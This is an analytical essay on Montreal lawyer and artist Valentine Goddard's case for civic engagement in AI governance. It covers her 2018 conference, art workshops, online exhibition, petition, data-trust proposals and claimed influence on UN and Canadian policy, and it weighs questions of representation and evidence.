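# Valentine Goddard's case for civic engagement and democratic deliberation in AI policy

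## The 2018 Montreal conference and Goddard's argument for public dialogue on AI

Valentine Goddard is a Montreal lawyer, mediator and artist who argues that citizens and civil society (non-profits, community groups, unions and associations outside government and business) should help decide how artificial intelligence (AI) is governed. According to an early Thrival Festival biography, she was a member of the Quebec Bar, practised refugee, labour, social and administrative law, taught comparative law in Japan, and worked on cultural mediation projects for human rights education. The non-profit AI Impact Alliance, which runs her conferences, art programmes and policy work, says she founded it in 2017. AMLD's *Valentine Goddard*, a profile on a machine-learning conference's site, describes the alliance's earlier aim as equipping civil society groups with machine learning, but the alliance now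 puts artists at the centre of its mission. Her public case for involving citizens dates from a conference in January 2018 and an article she published the next month.

Civic engagement, public consultation and deliberation overlap in ordinary speech, but the differences matter for judging what Goddard's events achieved. Civic engagement is the broadest term and covers any activity through which members of the public take part in public decisions, from attending a workshop to signing a petition. In a public consultation, an authority asks for views and remains free to ignore them. Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants receive information, exchange reasons and may change their minds before they recommend something.

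Suppose a city wants to use software to rank applicants for social housing. If it posts the plan online and invites comments for thirty days, it is consulting. A tenants' group that collects signatures against the plan is practising civic engagement, even though nobody in authority asked for its opinion. If forty residents spend two weekends questioning the developer, housing officers and people on the waiting list, argue over what should count as need, and then write recommendations, they have deliberated. This exercise is deliberative because of how the residents reached their views, but it can also be consultative if the city has made little commitment to act on their recommendations.

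The Université de Montréal ran its own public process on AI in the same months. Its *La Déclaration* gives three reasons for choosing deliberation: it settles ethical controversies collectively, improves the quality of thinking about responsible AI, and makes the resulting proposals more legitimate. Good thinking does not guarantee legitimacy, since well-briefed specialists may reason very well and still have no claim to speak for anyone else. This is also the main difficulty with Goddard's conference.

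### The conference

The event was called AI on a Social Mission, or *IA en mission sociale* in French. NewCities' *How will AI transform our cities?* (2018), the programme of a Montreal meeting that March, lists the French name beside Goddard's. IVADO's *AI on a Social Mission* (2018), an advance listing from a Montreal research consortium, gave a single date, 25 January 2018, with tickets from $40 to $400. Goddard later wrote that the event lasted two days. There was probably a second day on 26 January, because Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* records a presentation on that date at "AI in social work", which looks like a mistranslation of the French name.

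Goddard's article, "AI on a social mission", appeared in Policy Options, the magazine of Canada's Institute for Research on Public Policy. Librarianship.ca's list of the articles in the same series, *Ethical and Social Dimensions of AI (Updated)* (2018), dates it to 21 February 2018, which fits her remark that the conference took place "last month".

Goddard, who organised the conference, reports that it sold out, with about 200 participants. Her total includes researchers in AI, data science, ethics and social innovation, as well as 50 non-profits, apparently counted as organisations rather than as individual attendees. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave the keynote and called AI "both a hope and a danger". Start-ups then described how they used AI to save lives, support personalised education or make information on mental health easier to find, and expert panels discussed open data, the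 law and access to the technology.

Participants also met in small discussion groups that mixed disciplines, and the recommendations in the article came out of the conference. According to IVADO's listing, the groups would "dream up our ideal AI implementation", look at the tools that could make it real, and consider how society could support non-profits and socially minded businesses. The question of whether some uses of AI should go ahead at all was not part of that brief, though nothing suggests that anyone stopped participants from asking it.

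The groups therefore had some features of deliberation, since people heard information, talked across professions and proposed measures. But Goddard does not explain how suggestions from separate groups became the conference's recommendations, whether anyone voted, or what dissenters thought. She reports a "loud and resounding consensus" on access to data, but her own account is the only evidence she gives for its strength. She also does not mention any public authority that had commissioned the recommendations or agreed to respond to them. In the terms set out above, this was civic engagement with a deliberative part, organised from outside government.

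### The argument of the article

Most of the article reports recommendations, with Goddard's argument scattered among them. She argues, roughly, that AI systems embed values, that those values belong to the whole society, and that people cannot weigh them without understanding AI. Civil society must therefore have the means to spread that understanding and hold an open dialogue.

Goddard assumes that AI systems embed values. She writes of values that Canadians will want in their policies, their laws and "eventually" in autonomous systems, but doesn't show how a value gets into software. A simple example supports her claim. A benefits office might receive 1,000 claims, 50 of them fraudulent, and use a program to flag suspicious ones. On a strict setting, the program catches 40 frauds but also flags 100 honest claimants. On a lenient setting, it catches 25 frauds and flags 20 honest claimants.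 The strict setting therefore catches 15 more frauds but puts 80 more honest people under investigation. Engineering alone can't settle whether that trade is worth making, so whoever picks the setting makes a judgement about fairness that the program then applies to every claimant.

Goddard argues briefly that society as a whole should make such judgements, because questions of privacy, consent and the redistribution of wealth are "fundamental to the governing of our society". One of her examples is whether a government may impose automatic consent to data-sharing for the sake of public health. A doctor can estimate the health benefit and a computer scientist can estimate the risk of a leak, but neither has special standing to say how much privacy a citizen should give up.

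Goddard assumes that the society has common values for a dialogue to find. Few people oppose the ones she lists (democracy, equality, diversity, safety, sustainability) in the abstract. Disputes begin when two of them conflict, for example when a system that makes streets safer monitors some neighbourhoods more closely than others. She calls twice for a "united front", which suggests that she expected dialogue to end in agreement. It may equally end in clearer disagreement, and she proposes no rule for that case.

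AI literacy means understanding enough about how AI works and what it affects to judge its use and take part in decisions about it. Goddard, who calls it "digital literacy", bases the need for it on emotion. She argues that AI's complexity intimidates people and its possible effects frighten them, so to "feel reassured" they need to know how it works and how it can benefit them. This seems too weak a reason for her argument. Teaching meant to reassure people presupposes an answer to the question they are about to weigh, and someone who understood the benefits office's program might reasonably become more worried. A stronger reason is that people who don't know the program makes two kinds of mistake can't say which kind is worse. It is debatable how much technical knowledge that takes. People don't need to know how engineers built the program to have a view on 80 needless investigations, and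 a welfare adviser who has sat with wrongly accused claimants may understand the harm better than the engineers do.

Goddard concludes that civil society "must be given the means" to raise literacy and hold an inclusive dialogue. This requires a reason for choosing civil society, since schools, public libraries, broadcasters and governments can also teach people and bring them together. The only reason in the article is that community organisations represent citizens. Goddard said a little more in an October 2020 interview. According to Gatewood's (2021) summary in *AI for Good*, she said that AI should be in the hands of organisations that already work for their communities and bridge the digital divide.

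Rhodri Davies, writing as head of policy at the Charities Aid Foundation in Britain, gives a fuller version of the premise in *Where are the charities in the great AI debate?* He argued that AI's harms will probably reach marginalised groups first and hit them hardest, so the charities that work with those groups need to be able to speak up. He thought many charities were not yet aware of the issues and that governments and the technology industry should help them catch up, whereas Goddard does not say who should pay. Neither addresses the problem that charities that learned about AI at the industry's expense might find it harder to criticise the industry.

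### What the participants recommended

According to Goddard, much of the support at the conference went to an independent public body to oversee AI. People who had been refused a service by an automated system could complain to this body. Its staff would look for patterns across complaints, independent experts would audit the systems concerned, and the body would recommend changes. Goddard mentions an ombudsman, a watchdog, an auditing bureau and something like a financial market authority as possible models. An ombudsman typically investigates and recommends, while a financial regulator can usually impose penalties. The article doesn't choose between the models, so it leaves open whether a company could ignore the body's findings.

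The discussion groups also "pushed strongly" for an ethical AI certificate, similar to certification to the standards of the International Organization for Standardization. Under such a scheme, an assessor checks a product against a standard's requirements, and buyers or governments can insist on the certificate. Participants wanted quick assessments because of the commercial and military race in AI, with a fast track for some categories on grounds of public good and safety. Faster assessments tend to be less thorough, which is a particular problem for products fast-tracked for safety reasons. Certification also does not remove the need to debate values, because someone has to define what "ethical" requires before an assessor can check it.

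Participants suggested entrusting data to a public body that would keep it accessible and of good quality. For non-profits, they proposed a data co-op in each sector. For example, a city's food banks might pool their records in a jointly owned organisation, hire an analyst none of them could afford alone, and vote on who else may use the data. Goddard describes the communities as owners of the co-op, but it is unclear whether that means the food banks or their clients. The distinction matters because the records are about the clients, and a co-op run by organisations could vote to share them without the clients' consent.

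The article calls for legal reforms that would give citizens the rights they need to make use of its other proposals. These include privacy, control over their data, protection against psychological manipulation, and a right to explanation and appeal where algorithms make predictions or decisions that put human rights at stake. The right to an explanation supports the oversight body because people who do not know that a program refused their claim have no reason to complain about the program.

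Participants proposed a tax break for organisations that collaborate across sectors, modelled on the relief that companies get for research and development. They also proposed a tax on profitable uses of data, with the revenue going to public services and to AI research for the public good. The tax would be harder to design than the tax break, since most businesses now profit from data in some way and legislators would have to decide which profits count.

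The last proposal is a Social Impact Index, which would rate how much value a company contributes to society, to guide investors and public funders. It would draw on social return on investment, which is the money value assigned to a programme's social effects divided by the programme's cost. In a hypothetical example, a course in digital skills costs $100,000 and takes 50 people. Twenty of them find work, and all 50 report feeling less isolated. If evaluators value each job at $10,000 and each person's reduced isolation at $1,000, the benefits total $250,000 ($200,000 plus $50,000), and the ratio is 2.5 to 1.

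Both parts of that total rest on choices. If half of the twenty would have found work anyway, the credit for jobs falls to $100,000 and the ratio to 1.5 to 1. A good study could help settle how many would have found work, but the value of relieving loneliness is a matter of judgement. An evaluator who values it at $4,000 for each of the 50 people gets a total of $400,000 and a ratio of 4 to 1, while one who gives it no value gets 2 to 1. If a government funded only programmes that scored above 3, the course's funding would depend on this judgement. Setting the value is the kind of public choice that Goddard's argument requires, so the index needs public dialogue before anyone can use it as a guide. She adds that governments could use algorithms to work out a company's rating and whether it should receive public money. The proposed oversight body would presumably have to audit those algorithms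 as well.

Several of these measures would benefit the kinds of people who attended the conference. Non-profits would gain data tools and funding, researchers would gain data, and socially minded start-ups would gain a rating that favours them. This makes it more important to ask who attended and on whose behalf, though it doesn't make the proposals bad.

### Who elected the non-profits?

Goddard answers that events like hers let citizens be heard "through the organizations that represent them". The obvious objection is that nobody chose these organisations as representatives. The political theorist Laura Montanaro, in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, sets out the standard view that democratic representatives must be authorised by election and accountable to constituents for their performance in office. Groups such as Oxfam and Amnesty International are neither,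 so on most standard accounts their claims to represent people are undemocratic however much good they do. The Economist taunted such groups in 2000 by asking who had elected Oxfam, as Montanaro recounts in *Who Elected Oxfam?*. Similarly, the clients of a Montreal food bank did not appoint its director and cannot dismiss her, and her funders probably have much more power over her than the clients do.

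*No international democratic representation without institution* makes a related criticism of international organisations, which often invite outside groups without examining whom those groups represent. Goddard's report of her own conference also leaves unclear whom the non-profits represented. She gives their number but not their names or memberships, and she does not indicate whether they had asked their clients about AI before coming.

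Montanaro herself does not think the objection is decisive. She holds that unelected actors can represent people democratically, though they do not always do so, and that seeing this requires looking beyond elections. Part of her reply, in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, is that people with a shared interest may not exist as a group until somebody claims to speak for them. By accepting or rejecting that claim, they exercise a kind of self-government. Some evidence suggests that people value such representation. De Wilde, Vik and colleagues report in *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* that the activists Greta Thunberg and Patrisse Cullors can make citizens feel politically represented, and that this raises satisfaction with democracy, particularly among marginalised groups.

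Elections also leave people out. Refugee claimants, whom Goddard would have met through her legal practice, cannot vote in Canada, and neither can children. A non-profit may be their only organised voice, so insisting on elected representatives could leave them with no one to speak for them.

Still, Montanaro's reply depends on people being able to reject a claim made on their behalf, which requires that they know about it and are free to object. The 2018 conference does not clearly meet this condition. Members of a tenants' union who dislike its position can resign and stop paying fees, but someone who depends on a charity for food or for help with an asylum claim has much less freedom to contradict it. Thunberg's followers also know what she says, whereas Goddard does not report that the 50 non-profits took the recommendations back to the people they serve. The fairest reading of her claim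 is that the organisations brought valuable knowledge of their clients' problems to the discussion but had no mandate from those clients. Her recommendations show what a group of interested non-profits, researchers and entrepreneurs wanted in early 2018, but they are poor evidence of what Montrealers wanted.

An organiser can also go to the public directly. The Université de Montréal's process included weekend citizen cafés in public libraries in March and April 2018. According to the university's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part in 15 deliberation workshops over three months. The process also involved organisations, with a discussion at Haïti House in April and an October retreat for about 50 elected officials and employees from unions. People who volunteer to discuss AI in a library at the weekend are unlikely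 to be a cross-section of the city either, which is why some organisers choose participants by lot. But those who came could speak for themselves, and they did not need a $40 conference ticket to take part.

Goddard's conference continued, and AI Impact Alliance counts five editions. Benyekhlef and Callipel (2019), in *Partenariat et participation du Laboratoire de cyberjustice à la conférence IA*, provide outside evidence of at least one later edition, recording the Cyberjustice Laboratory's partnership in the conference of 21–22 March 2019. AI on Social Mission's *AIOASM 2020 Program* (2020) advertised two days on an inclusive economic recovery, with plenty of time for questions.

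The fifth edition took place online on 16 and 17 November 2022. AI Impact Alliance's *5th edition Program Overview* (2022) says that the conference had reached more than a hundred thousand viewers over five years and engaged a record number of participants from groups underrepresented in AI. It does not explain how they were counted, and the number of viewers does not show how many people took part in deliberation. Most of the 2022 sessions were talks or panels by specialists, on subjects such as the carbon emissions of AI and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, and several set aside ten or twenty minutes for questions or discussion. An hour-long session on children's rights allowed the audience to join in, and a forty-minute session covered a board game about responsible AI. The talk on civil society organisations and literacy, which were central to Goddard's argument in 2018, lasted half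 an hour at the end of the first day.

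## Art workshops, an exhibition and a petition as ways into AI policy

Most of Goddard's 2022 conference consisted of talks by specialists, which mainly suit people who already follow AI policy. She has also tried to bring people into the debate through art. *Emerging Scientific Orientations in Machine Learning System Design and Best Curatorial Practices*, a book chapter written around 2021, gives the fullest version of her case. In it, she describes the arts as a tool for literacy and "a means of civic engagement in a digital democracy".

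In 2019, for a project on gender bias, Goddard gave an early image generator words for woman, beauty and imperfection, and it produced a pear. Image generators learn from large collections of captioned pictures, so an odd result can show viewers some of what the program has learned, even if they can't read code. But a single result could be a fluke. To find out whether the program regularly reduces women to a body shape, someone would have to enter the same words a few hundred times and count the results.

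Goddard also expects art to reach people who would not come to a policy event. Based on research by Sommer and Klöckner, she recommends showing art in public places rather than institutions, partly because people may think art is for an elite. She also concludes from their research that artists should avoid dystopian scenes and give audiences solutions and a sense that they can act. This advice improves on her 2018 aim of reassuring people, since someone can feel able to act and still be worried. But it could discourage artists from showing that a system is too harmful to use at all.

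Art may also help people express values that they would struggle to put in a formal submission. In the interview that Gatewood summarised, Goddard said that art offers an embodied experience and helps people empathise with a situation. Someone who would never write to a parliamentary committee about automated benefits decisions might play a claimant in a short scene and explain what felt unfair. Somebody still has to turn that reaction into a proposal, and can change it a good deal.

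The chapter also draws on Quebec's Civil Code, which requires consent to be free and informed. Goddard reasons that people can't give informed consent to the use of their data unless they understand what the choice will lead to. Art can help them understand this, but it can't make their consent free. For example, a job applicant may fully understand a company's video-screening software and still have to accept it to be considered.

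### Art Impact AI

AI Impact Alliance ran the Art Impact AI workshops in 2019 with UKAI Projects, which supports artists working outside established institutions. The Canada Council for the Arts funded the workshops. Cooper's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts* announced a free, bilingual, day-long workshop with 20 places, to be held in Fredericton, New Brunswick, on 16 September. Goddard and Jerrold McGrath, who had spent ten years leading workshops at the Banff Centre, were to lead it. Participants needed no particular level of digital literacy, and the organisers wanted a mix of cultures and artistic disciplines.

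*Country-wide workshops teach artists about artificial intelligence* (2019), an independent report by Global News, describes a workshop tour of every province and territory. The instructors explained what AI could do in art and elsewhere, discussed its social, economic, political and ethical implications, and collected the artists' recommendations. McGrath said that if artists did not engage, "a lot of voices won't be heard". According to Goddard, artists from communities underrepresented in AI also designed games for the programme. The games prompted discussion of facial recognition, recommendation systems and software that supports official or business decisions.

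AI Impact Alliance says the programme engaged over 250 artists. The total is plausible, since one full workshop of 20 in each of Canada's thirteen provinces and territories would have reached 260 people, but the organisation is the only source for it. The last workshop was scheduled for Montreal in April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most public gatherings.

The workshops were free and open to beginners, whereas the 2018 conference charged for tickets, so the workshops probably reached people who would have missed a policy event. But they were mostly for artists. The wider public would have benefited only if those artists used what they learned in work that other people saw, and the number of participants doesn't show whether they did.

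Goddard wrote a report on the programme. AI Impact Alliance's *The Art + AI Platform* summarises the report's message as the "vital role" of the arts in determining how much AI benefits society, and credits the report's recommendations with influencing international policy on digital governance. Goddard told Global News something similar during the tour, so the message gives little idea of what the artists added.

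### Algorithmic Frontiers

Goddard's online exhibition opened on 8 March 2024 with support from a Mozilla award for art about technology. It has 12 works, each with notes on what inspired it, how she made it and what policy questions it raises. In *Algorithmic Frontiers*, Goddard estimates that a visit takes ten minutes, or hours for those who follow up the questions.

Goddard's most instructive works record failures by AI tools. In the notes to *Algorithmic Molds*, she reports that video generators undressed a young girl she had drawn, and lightened an older woman of colour's skin and smoothed away her wrinkles. Goddard spent a couple of hours painting the woman's features back in, and the software removed them again in seconds. She concludes that people whom AI misrepresents have to give it more of their time and their own art to get a fair picture, a point visitors can understand without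 a definition of bias.

Goddard's *Feet in the Water*, made from film of her mother-in-law's feet, deals with consent. She explains that under the user agreement of RunwayML, a video generator, artists keep ownership of what they upload but allow the company to learn from it and make money from the improvements. This is a good practical lesson, but she relied partly on ChatGPT to explain the contract, and its answer moves from the terms to possible military uses, so a visitor can't easily tell what artists are agreeing to.

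The exhibition is based on words collected from women in more than 40 countries. Mozilla Foundation's *Interactive digital exhibit by Mozilla Creative Media Awardee Valentine Goddard* (2024) lists the three prompts as "Woman", "Beauty" and "Imperfection", and dates the collection to February 2020. That date is doubtful, because Goddard cites research from August 2021 in a chapter where she describes the collection as still growing, with nearly 2,000 words after one month. It later reached nearly 3,000. The app asked each contributor for nine words, so if everyone gave all nine, about 330 people took part, or around eight per country.

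The Mozilla Foundation calls the words a training dataset and says they generated the artwork, but Goddard describes a looser connection in her notes. She mostly fed her own paintings and films into commercial generators, took ideas from the words, and painted some of the words onto the results. One work, *Fish*, is a digital print made without AI, though a generated video accompanies it. The contributors therefore influenced Goddard and, through her, the exhibition's visitors, but her notes give no sign that they changed how any image generator represents women.

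The exhibition also has a chatbot, Explor'art, which uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a typical RAG system, the developer chooses some documents and cuts them into short passages. Software converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. If a visitor asks, "Can I copyright a picture I made with AI?", the software converts the question in the same way and finds perhaps the three closest passages. It then sends the question and those passages to a language model, which uses the passages to write an answer.

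Mozilla Foundation describes the chatbot as trained on policy documents and artworks that Goddard provided, rather than on a massive web dataset. This is probably misleading, because most such systems use the chosen documents only as reference material for a language model already trained on huge amounts of web text. Retrieving passages from those documents makes answers easier to check, but the model can still misread a passage and keeps any biases from its earlier training. The choice of documents matters even more in a tool for public debate. If they all favour paying artists for training data, visitors won't see the case against it and may mistake one side's position for a consensus.

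For discussion, Goddard used Pol.is, a website where people typically vote on one another's short statements and the software groups those who vote alike. She tells visitors that she wrote the opening comments, which appear as anonymous. Organisers commonly post a few statements first so that people have something to respond to. But if few people join in, the organiser's views could pass for public opinion, so anyone using the results would need to know how many took part and which statements Goddard wrote.

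### The generative AI petition

Goddard's petition, launched under the name Art Impact AI Coalition, has a little over 2,000 signatures. As Goddard sets out its eight guidelines, working with artists on responsible AI means supporting:

1. art that acknowledges the politics of AI and contributes to its governance;
2. scenarios that give people a sense of agency and avoid dystopia or panic;
3. interactive and immersive work that helps people learn together;
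4. inclusion in design, which funders could judge by asking who leads a project and who benefits;
5. public art in neighbourhoods more than in institutions;
6. recognition and credit for different sources of knowledge;
7. authentic projects with concrete objectives, such as human rights or reconciliation with Indigenous peoples;
8. policies that respect artists' intellectual property and moral rights (such as the right to be named as author), and cultural intellectual property.

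The first seven guidelines closely follow the advice to curators in Goddard's earlier chapter, and only the eighth is directly a request for legal protection. Signers mostly endorsed principles Goddard had already written, which is civic engagement but not deliberation. The guidelines are also so easy to agree with that two people could both sign and then disagree about whether an AI company should need an artist's permission before using a painting. By contrast, the petition in Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* is a single sentence against unlicensed training. It drew more than 25,000 signatures and showed governments exactly what the signers opposed.

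AI Impact Alliance claims that the petition "has resulted in a significant number of large-scale consultations" on generative AI, but names none. In one follow-up, an update of 3 November 2023 titled *Generative AI Survey*, Goddard (2023) asked signers to complete a two-minute questionnaire from CARFAC Ontario, an artists' association. The update does not show that the petition caused this survey or any government consultation.

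Other groups were pressing the same issue at the time. Associations Now's *Arts Groups Launch Coalition to Address Impacts of AI* (2023) reports that the Human Artistry Campaign started in March 2023 with 40 member associations and soon had more than 70. Goddard's petition may have added to the pressure, but the claim that it led to a consultation should rest on an official document that cites it or an official who recalls acting on it.

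### The Resource Cluster and data trusts

The later Art, AI, Law and Society Resource Cluster goes further than the petition because it gives some artists time and money to work on the questions. AI Impact Alliance announced it on 8 May 2024 in *Art, AI, Law & Society Resource Cluster* (2024), with three paid fellowships, workshops and an annual conference. According to AI Impact Alliance's *The Art-Laws Grants*, each fellow would receive $5,000 and spend about 25 hours in workshops with specialists in AI, law and data. Fellows would help develop best practices, and their questions would guide the programme. Applicants needed no experience of AI. AI Impact Alliance listed an exhibition of the fellows' work for March 2025. The programme looks closer to deliberation than the petition does, but it involves three grant-holders rather than thousands of signers.

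One of the cluster's main ideas is a data trust for artists, in which people place rights over their data with a trustee who must manage those rights in their interests. A data co-op, which the 2018 conference proposed for non-profits, leaves control with its members. If 500 illustrators put their pictures in a trust and an AI company offered $100,000 to train on them, the trustee could refuse, forbid certain uses, or accept and pay each illustrator $200. The illustrators would gain bargaining power that none of them has alone, but each would earn little.

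AI Impact Alliance wants to study trusts in combination with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The combination makes sense because a RAG system can record which works it used for an answer, and a trust could pay the artists accordingly. It's much harder to determine how much one picture contributed to a model trained on millions. But a language model or image generator inside the RAG system may have been trained on work by artists who never agreed, and a trust for the retrieved works wouldn't compensate them.

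Data trusts have at least one working precedent, an experiment by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst with Serpentine, a London arts institution, which is mentioned in *Why technology needs artists* (Andrews and Hawcroft, 2025). The main difficulty is probably bargaining power. A campaigner quoted in The Art Newspaper (2025) says search tools have identified "billions" of images used without permission. A company that can take pictures freely has little reason to pay a trust for them, so data trusts depend on laws that require consent or payment, or on companies wanting work they can't get elsewhere.

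AI Impact Alliance says that it protects policy-making from the influence of large technology companies. Goddard reports that she refused a project with Google's DeepMind because only 5% of the budget was for the artist and the rest was for research and "disguised lobbying". Yet she thanks Microsoft for making the alliance's research possible. The alliance charges artists $10 for membership and offers a leadership role, on terms to be discussed, to "ambassadors" who pay $5,000 to $10,000. None of this proves that donors shape its recommendations, but an organisation with these aims should publish who pays it and what they get in return.

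### Do artists speak for the public or for themselves?

Artists have income at stake in AI policy, so they are not a neutral sample of citizens. The Art Newspaper reports that 58% of photographers in a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers said generative AI had affected them. Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future* describes a study of 335 freelance creative workers, run with four unions, which called for new policies to protect their rights and work. When artists meet to discuss AI, they understandably ask for things that help artists. For example, the ADAPT Centre reports that Ireland's AI Art Assembly recommended arts representation on an AI advisory council, training for cultural workers and fair pay.

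Goddard could reply that everyone in the debate, including the companies, has interests, and that a photographer who has lost work knows something about AI that a disinterested citizen doesn't. That is a good reason to hear artists, but not to let them decide for other people, such as students or small charities, who might prefer cheap image tools to stronger copyright.

Goddard can better answer the charge of self-interest on subjects outside the arts. The workshops covered facial recognition and decision software, and one of the exhibition's works concerns reproductive health. Artists have no special financial stake in whether police use facial recognition, so the charge mostly doesn't apply there. But they also have no special authority on these subjects. They are skilled at helping others see what is at stake, so they are useful as teachers and hosts of a public discussion, but not as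 substitutes for the public.

Artists also disagree among themselves. Creative Commons published an open letter to the US Congress from professional artists who use generative AI and argue that it lowers barriers to making art. An organisation that invites artists to hear "the artists' view" may hear only from those who share its concerns.

### Measuring more than attendance

The counts of over 250 participants, 40 countries and 2,000 signatures measure reach. They do not show whether anyone understood AI better afterwards or whether a government changed a decision. Learning could be tested fairly simply. Suppose 200 volunteers answer ten questions about automated decisions, and the organisers assign half of them at random to an art workshop and half to an ordinary lecture of the same length. Both groups average 4 beforehand, and afterwards the workshop group averages 7 and the lecture group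 6. Without the lecture group, the organisers might credit art with all three points, when it added only one. A second test six months later would show whether the gain lasted, and the organisers could also ask whether people had since joined a consultation or contacted a representative.

To show influence on policy, someone would have to trace a particular recommendation from the artists to the officials who received it and then to a decision, and check whether those officials had already planned to do the same thing.

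Goddard cites research in support of her methods. Niskar and colleagues found the arts to be among the most effective ways to help many citizens understand new technologies, and an exploratory study by Du Vignaux and colleagues found that people learn best from immersive installations when others are present. These findings make her approach reasonable, but they don't measure her own programmes. Much of the wider case for art and AI comes from practitioners. Andrews and Hawcroft collected 40 statements from people in art and technology, and Goldsmiths' *Report reveals creative engagement with AI* describes a study with five cases of creative practice. Both show what artists do, but neither compares art with another way of teaching the same thing.

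This kind of work can be evaluated. Bauer (2025), in *Creative Civics in Higher Education*, assessed a US fellowship that trained university teachers to use art for civic engagement, though its subject was voting, not AI. Art Impact AI could have started with something more modest, such as a short quiz at the beginning and end of each day. With 250 artists, this could have given a first indication of whether they understood more when they left than when they arrived.

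## Advice to the United Nations and the Canadian government, and what came of it

AI Impact Alliance says that Goddard's 2019 workshops for artists led to "UN policies highlighting the role of art in digital governance", but it does not name the policies. The most likely candidates come from a United Nations process on digital technology and social development, which Goddard advised in August 2020. That process produced enough documents to check the claim.

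Goddard's speaker biography at MUTEK Forum credits the workshops with the adoption of "international policies" on the arts and civil society. Her biography on the alliance's own site says only that her work "has contributed to" such policies, which is easier to defend than "led to". Many more documents mention civil society than mention art.

### From an expert meeting to a resolution

The meeting took place online from 4 to 7 August 2020. According to *Socially just transition towards sustainable development*, a page from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), over 80 experts from five world regions took part. They were to recommend ways to make the move to sustainable development fair and to examine how digital technology could help. Their conclusions would feed into a report by the Secretary-General, which the member states on the UN's Commission for Social Development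 would discuss in February 2021. The Commission would then propose a resolution to the Economic and Social Council.

UN DESA lists Goddard's contribution as "Recommendations for a socially just transition towards sustainable development", with a subtitle on ensuring that AI is a tool for social development and everyone's well-being. The title mentions neither art nor civil society, though the paper may discuss both.

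The UN Secretary-General's 2020 report, *Socially just transition towards sustainable development*, takes a position on participation close to Goddard's. The Secretary-General argues that laws on digital technology need "an inclusive and participative approach" because they affect so many different interests, and repeats this in his recommendations. He also suggests forums where governments, companies, designers and civil society groups representing marginalised people could discuss technology and innovation policy. His most specific proposal is a "broad national conversation" about laws on digital identity systems, with ways for people to opt out and to seek redress for misuse. Goddard had called for this kind of public dialogue in 2018.

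The arts appear once, in a passage about bringing technological expertise into government, and this falls far short of a policy on the role of art in digital governance. The Secretary-General recommends policy fellowships for "researchers and practitioners in science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics". His next sentence, on recruiting underrepresented groups, lists the same disciplines without the arts.

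Even less survived the negotiations. None of the 39 numbered paragraphs in the Commission's draft resolution, the United Nations' *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* (2021), mentions art or AI. The draft "takes note" of the Secretary-General's report, a diplomatic formula that implies neither approval nor disapproval. Governments kept much of his advice on affordable internet access and digital skills but dropped his recommendation on participatory regulation. The draft does invite them to work with civil society on getting excluded groups online, a much smaller role than helping to decide how governments regulate technology. It also reaffirms women's full participation in decisions about information technology. The United Nations lists the final resolution as 2021/10, under the same title.

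These documents don't support the claim about art, and they only partly support a claim about civil society. The alliance may have another UN policy in mind, and could settle the matter by naming it.

### Who put the words there?

The Secretary-General's remarks on participation resemble Goddard's views, but this doesn't show that she influenced them. The UN was using this language well before the meeting. In 2015, its member states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, and target 16.7 called for "responsive, inclusive, participatory and representative decision-making".

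The number of experts makes it harder to credit any one of them with a recommendation. Suppose 30 of the 80 recommended involving the public in digital legislation. Without Goddard, 29 would still have recommended it, and the report would probably have included the same sentence. All 30 could honestly recognise their own advice in the report, even if none of them individually made a difference.

Other participants are at least as likely to have influenced particular passages. Deborah Stine's paper proposed an international fellowship programme in science, technology and innovation policy, which matches the passage on fellowships much more closely than Goddard's title does. Goddard may have persuaded someone to add the arts to Stine's idea, but educators often add the arts to the standard list of technical subjects, so the addition could easily have come from someone else. Sheridan (2020),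 in *SPRU experts give recommendations to UN DESA on role of digital technologies*, reports that two University of Sussex researchers, Tommaso Ciarli and Maria Savona, also took part. Ciarli's paper was about steering research towards the UN's goals, and the Secretary-General recommends giving innovation more "directionality".

The Secretary-General's report has a clearer link to Richard Wilkinson, who spoke on inequality, than to Goddard. A footnote on the social harm that inequality does cites a book by Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, although the writers may already have known the book. The report and its footnotes don't name Goddard or her organisation. Better evidence of her influence would be a draft from before the meeting that lacked the relevant passage, or the recollection of the official who added it.

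Goddard's Startupfest biography calls her "a United Nations expert on AI policy and governance". She did take part in the 2020 meeting as an expert, along with about 80 others, but that isn't evidence of a permanent post. AI Impact Alliance says she also set up a group of experts from several countries to study gender equality and the environment in digital economies. It says she led the group in 2021 and 2022, and that the group's recommendations went before "UN stakeholders". The alliance also lists representing the Canadian government in Chile, Singapore, Brazil and Boston among its achievements. It does not report what any government or UN body did as a result.

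### Goddard's place in the federal advisory system

The same biographies describe Goddard as a member of Canada's AI Advisory Council, which the federal government created in 2019 to advise it on AI policy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry ministry, runs the council. ISED's *Member biographies* lists 11 members, and Goddard is not one of them.

She may have belonged earlier, because the minister announced a new membership on 6 March 2025, according to National Law Review, and the biographies probably date from 2023 or 2024. An older official list or a letter of appointment would settle the question. Without one, the only evidence of her membership is biographies that she or her organisation probably supplied.

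The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the new council had a stronger industry focus, with executives from companies such as the AI start-up Cohere and the retailer Canadian Tire. Of the 11 current members, five work for companies and five for AI research organisations. The remaining member heads the First Nations Technology Council. The new council has no artists, and no charities or tenants' groups of the kind Goddard wanted included.

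Members also have little independent power. They can oppose government policy at meetings, but under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the council can't publish a report without the ministry's approval.

### The public awareness workshops

The council's Public Awareness Working Group, which began in 2020, did the federal work closest to Goddard's own. Neither ISED's official membership list, *Public Awareness Working Group*, nor the group's final report, ISED's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes her as a member. The report does name AI Impact Alliance as an example of a Canadian civil society initiative and recommends it as one of several channels for promoting citizen engagement abroad. This is good independent evidence that people advising the government knew and valued her work. The report acknowledges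 the workshops' partner organisations by displaying their logos, so the alliance may have helped in some way that the text does not record.

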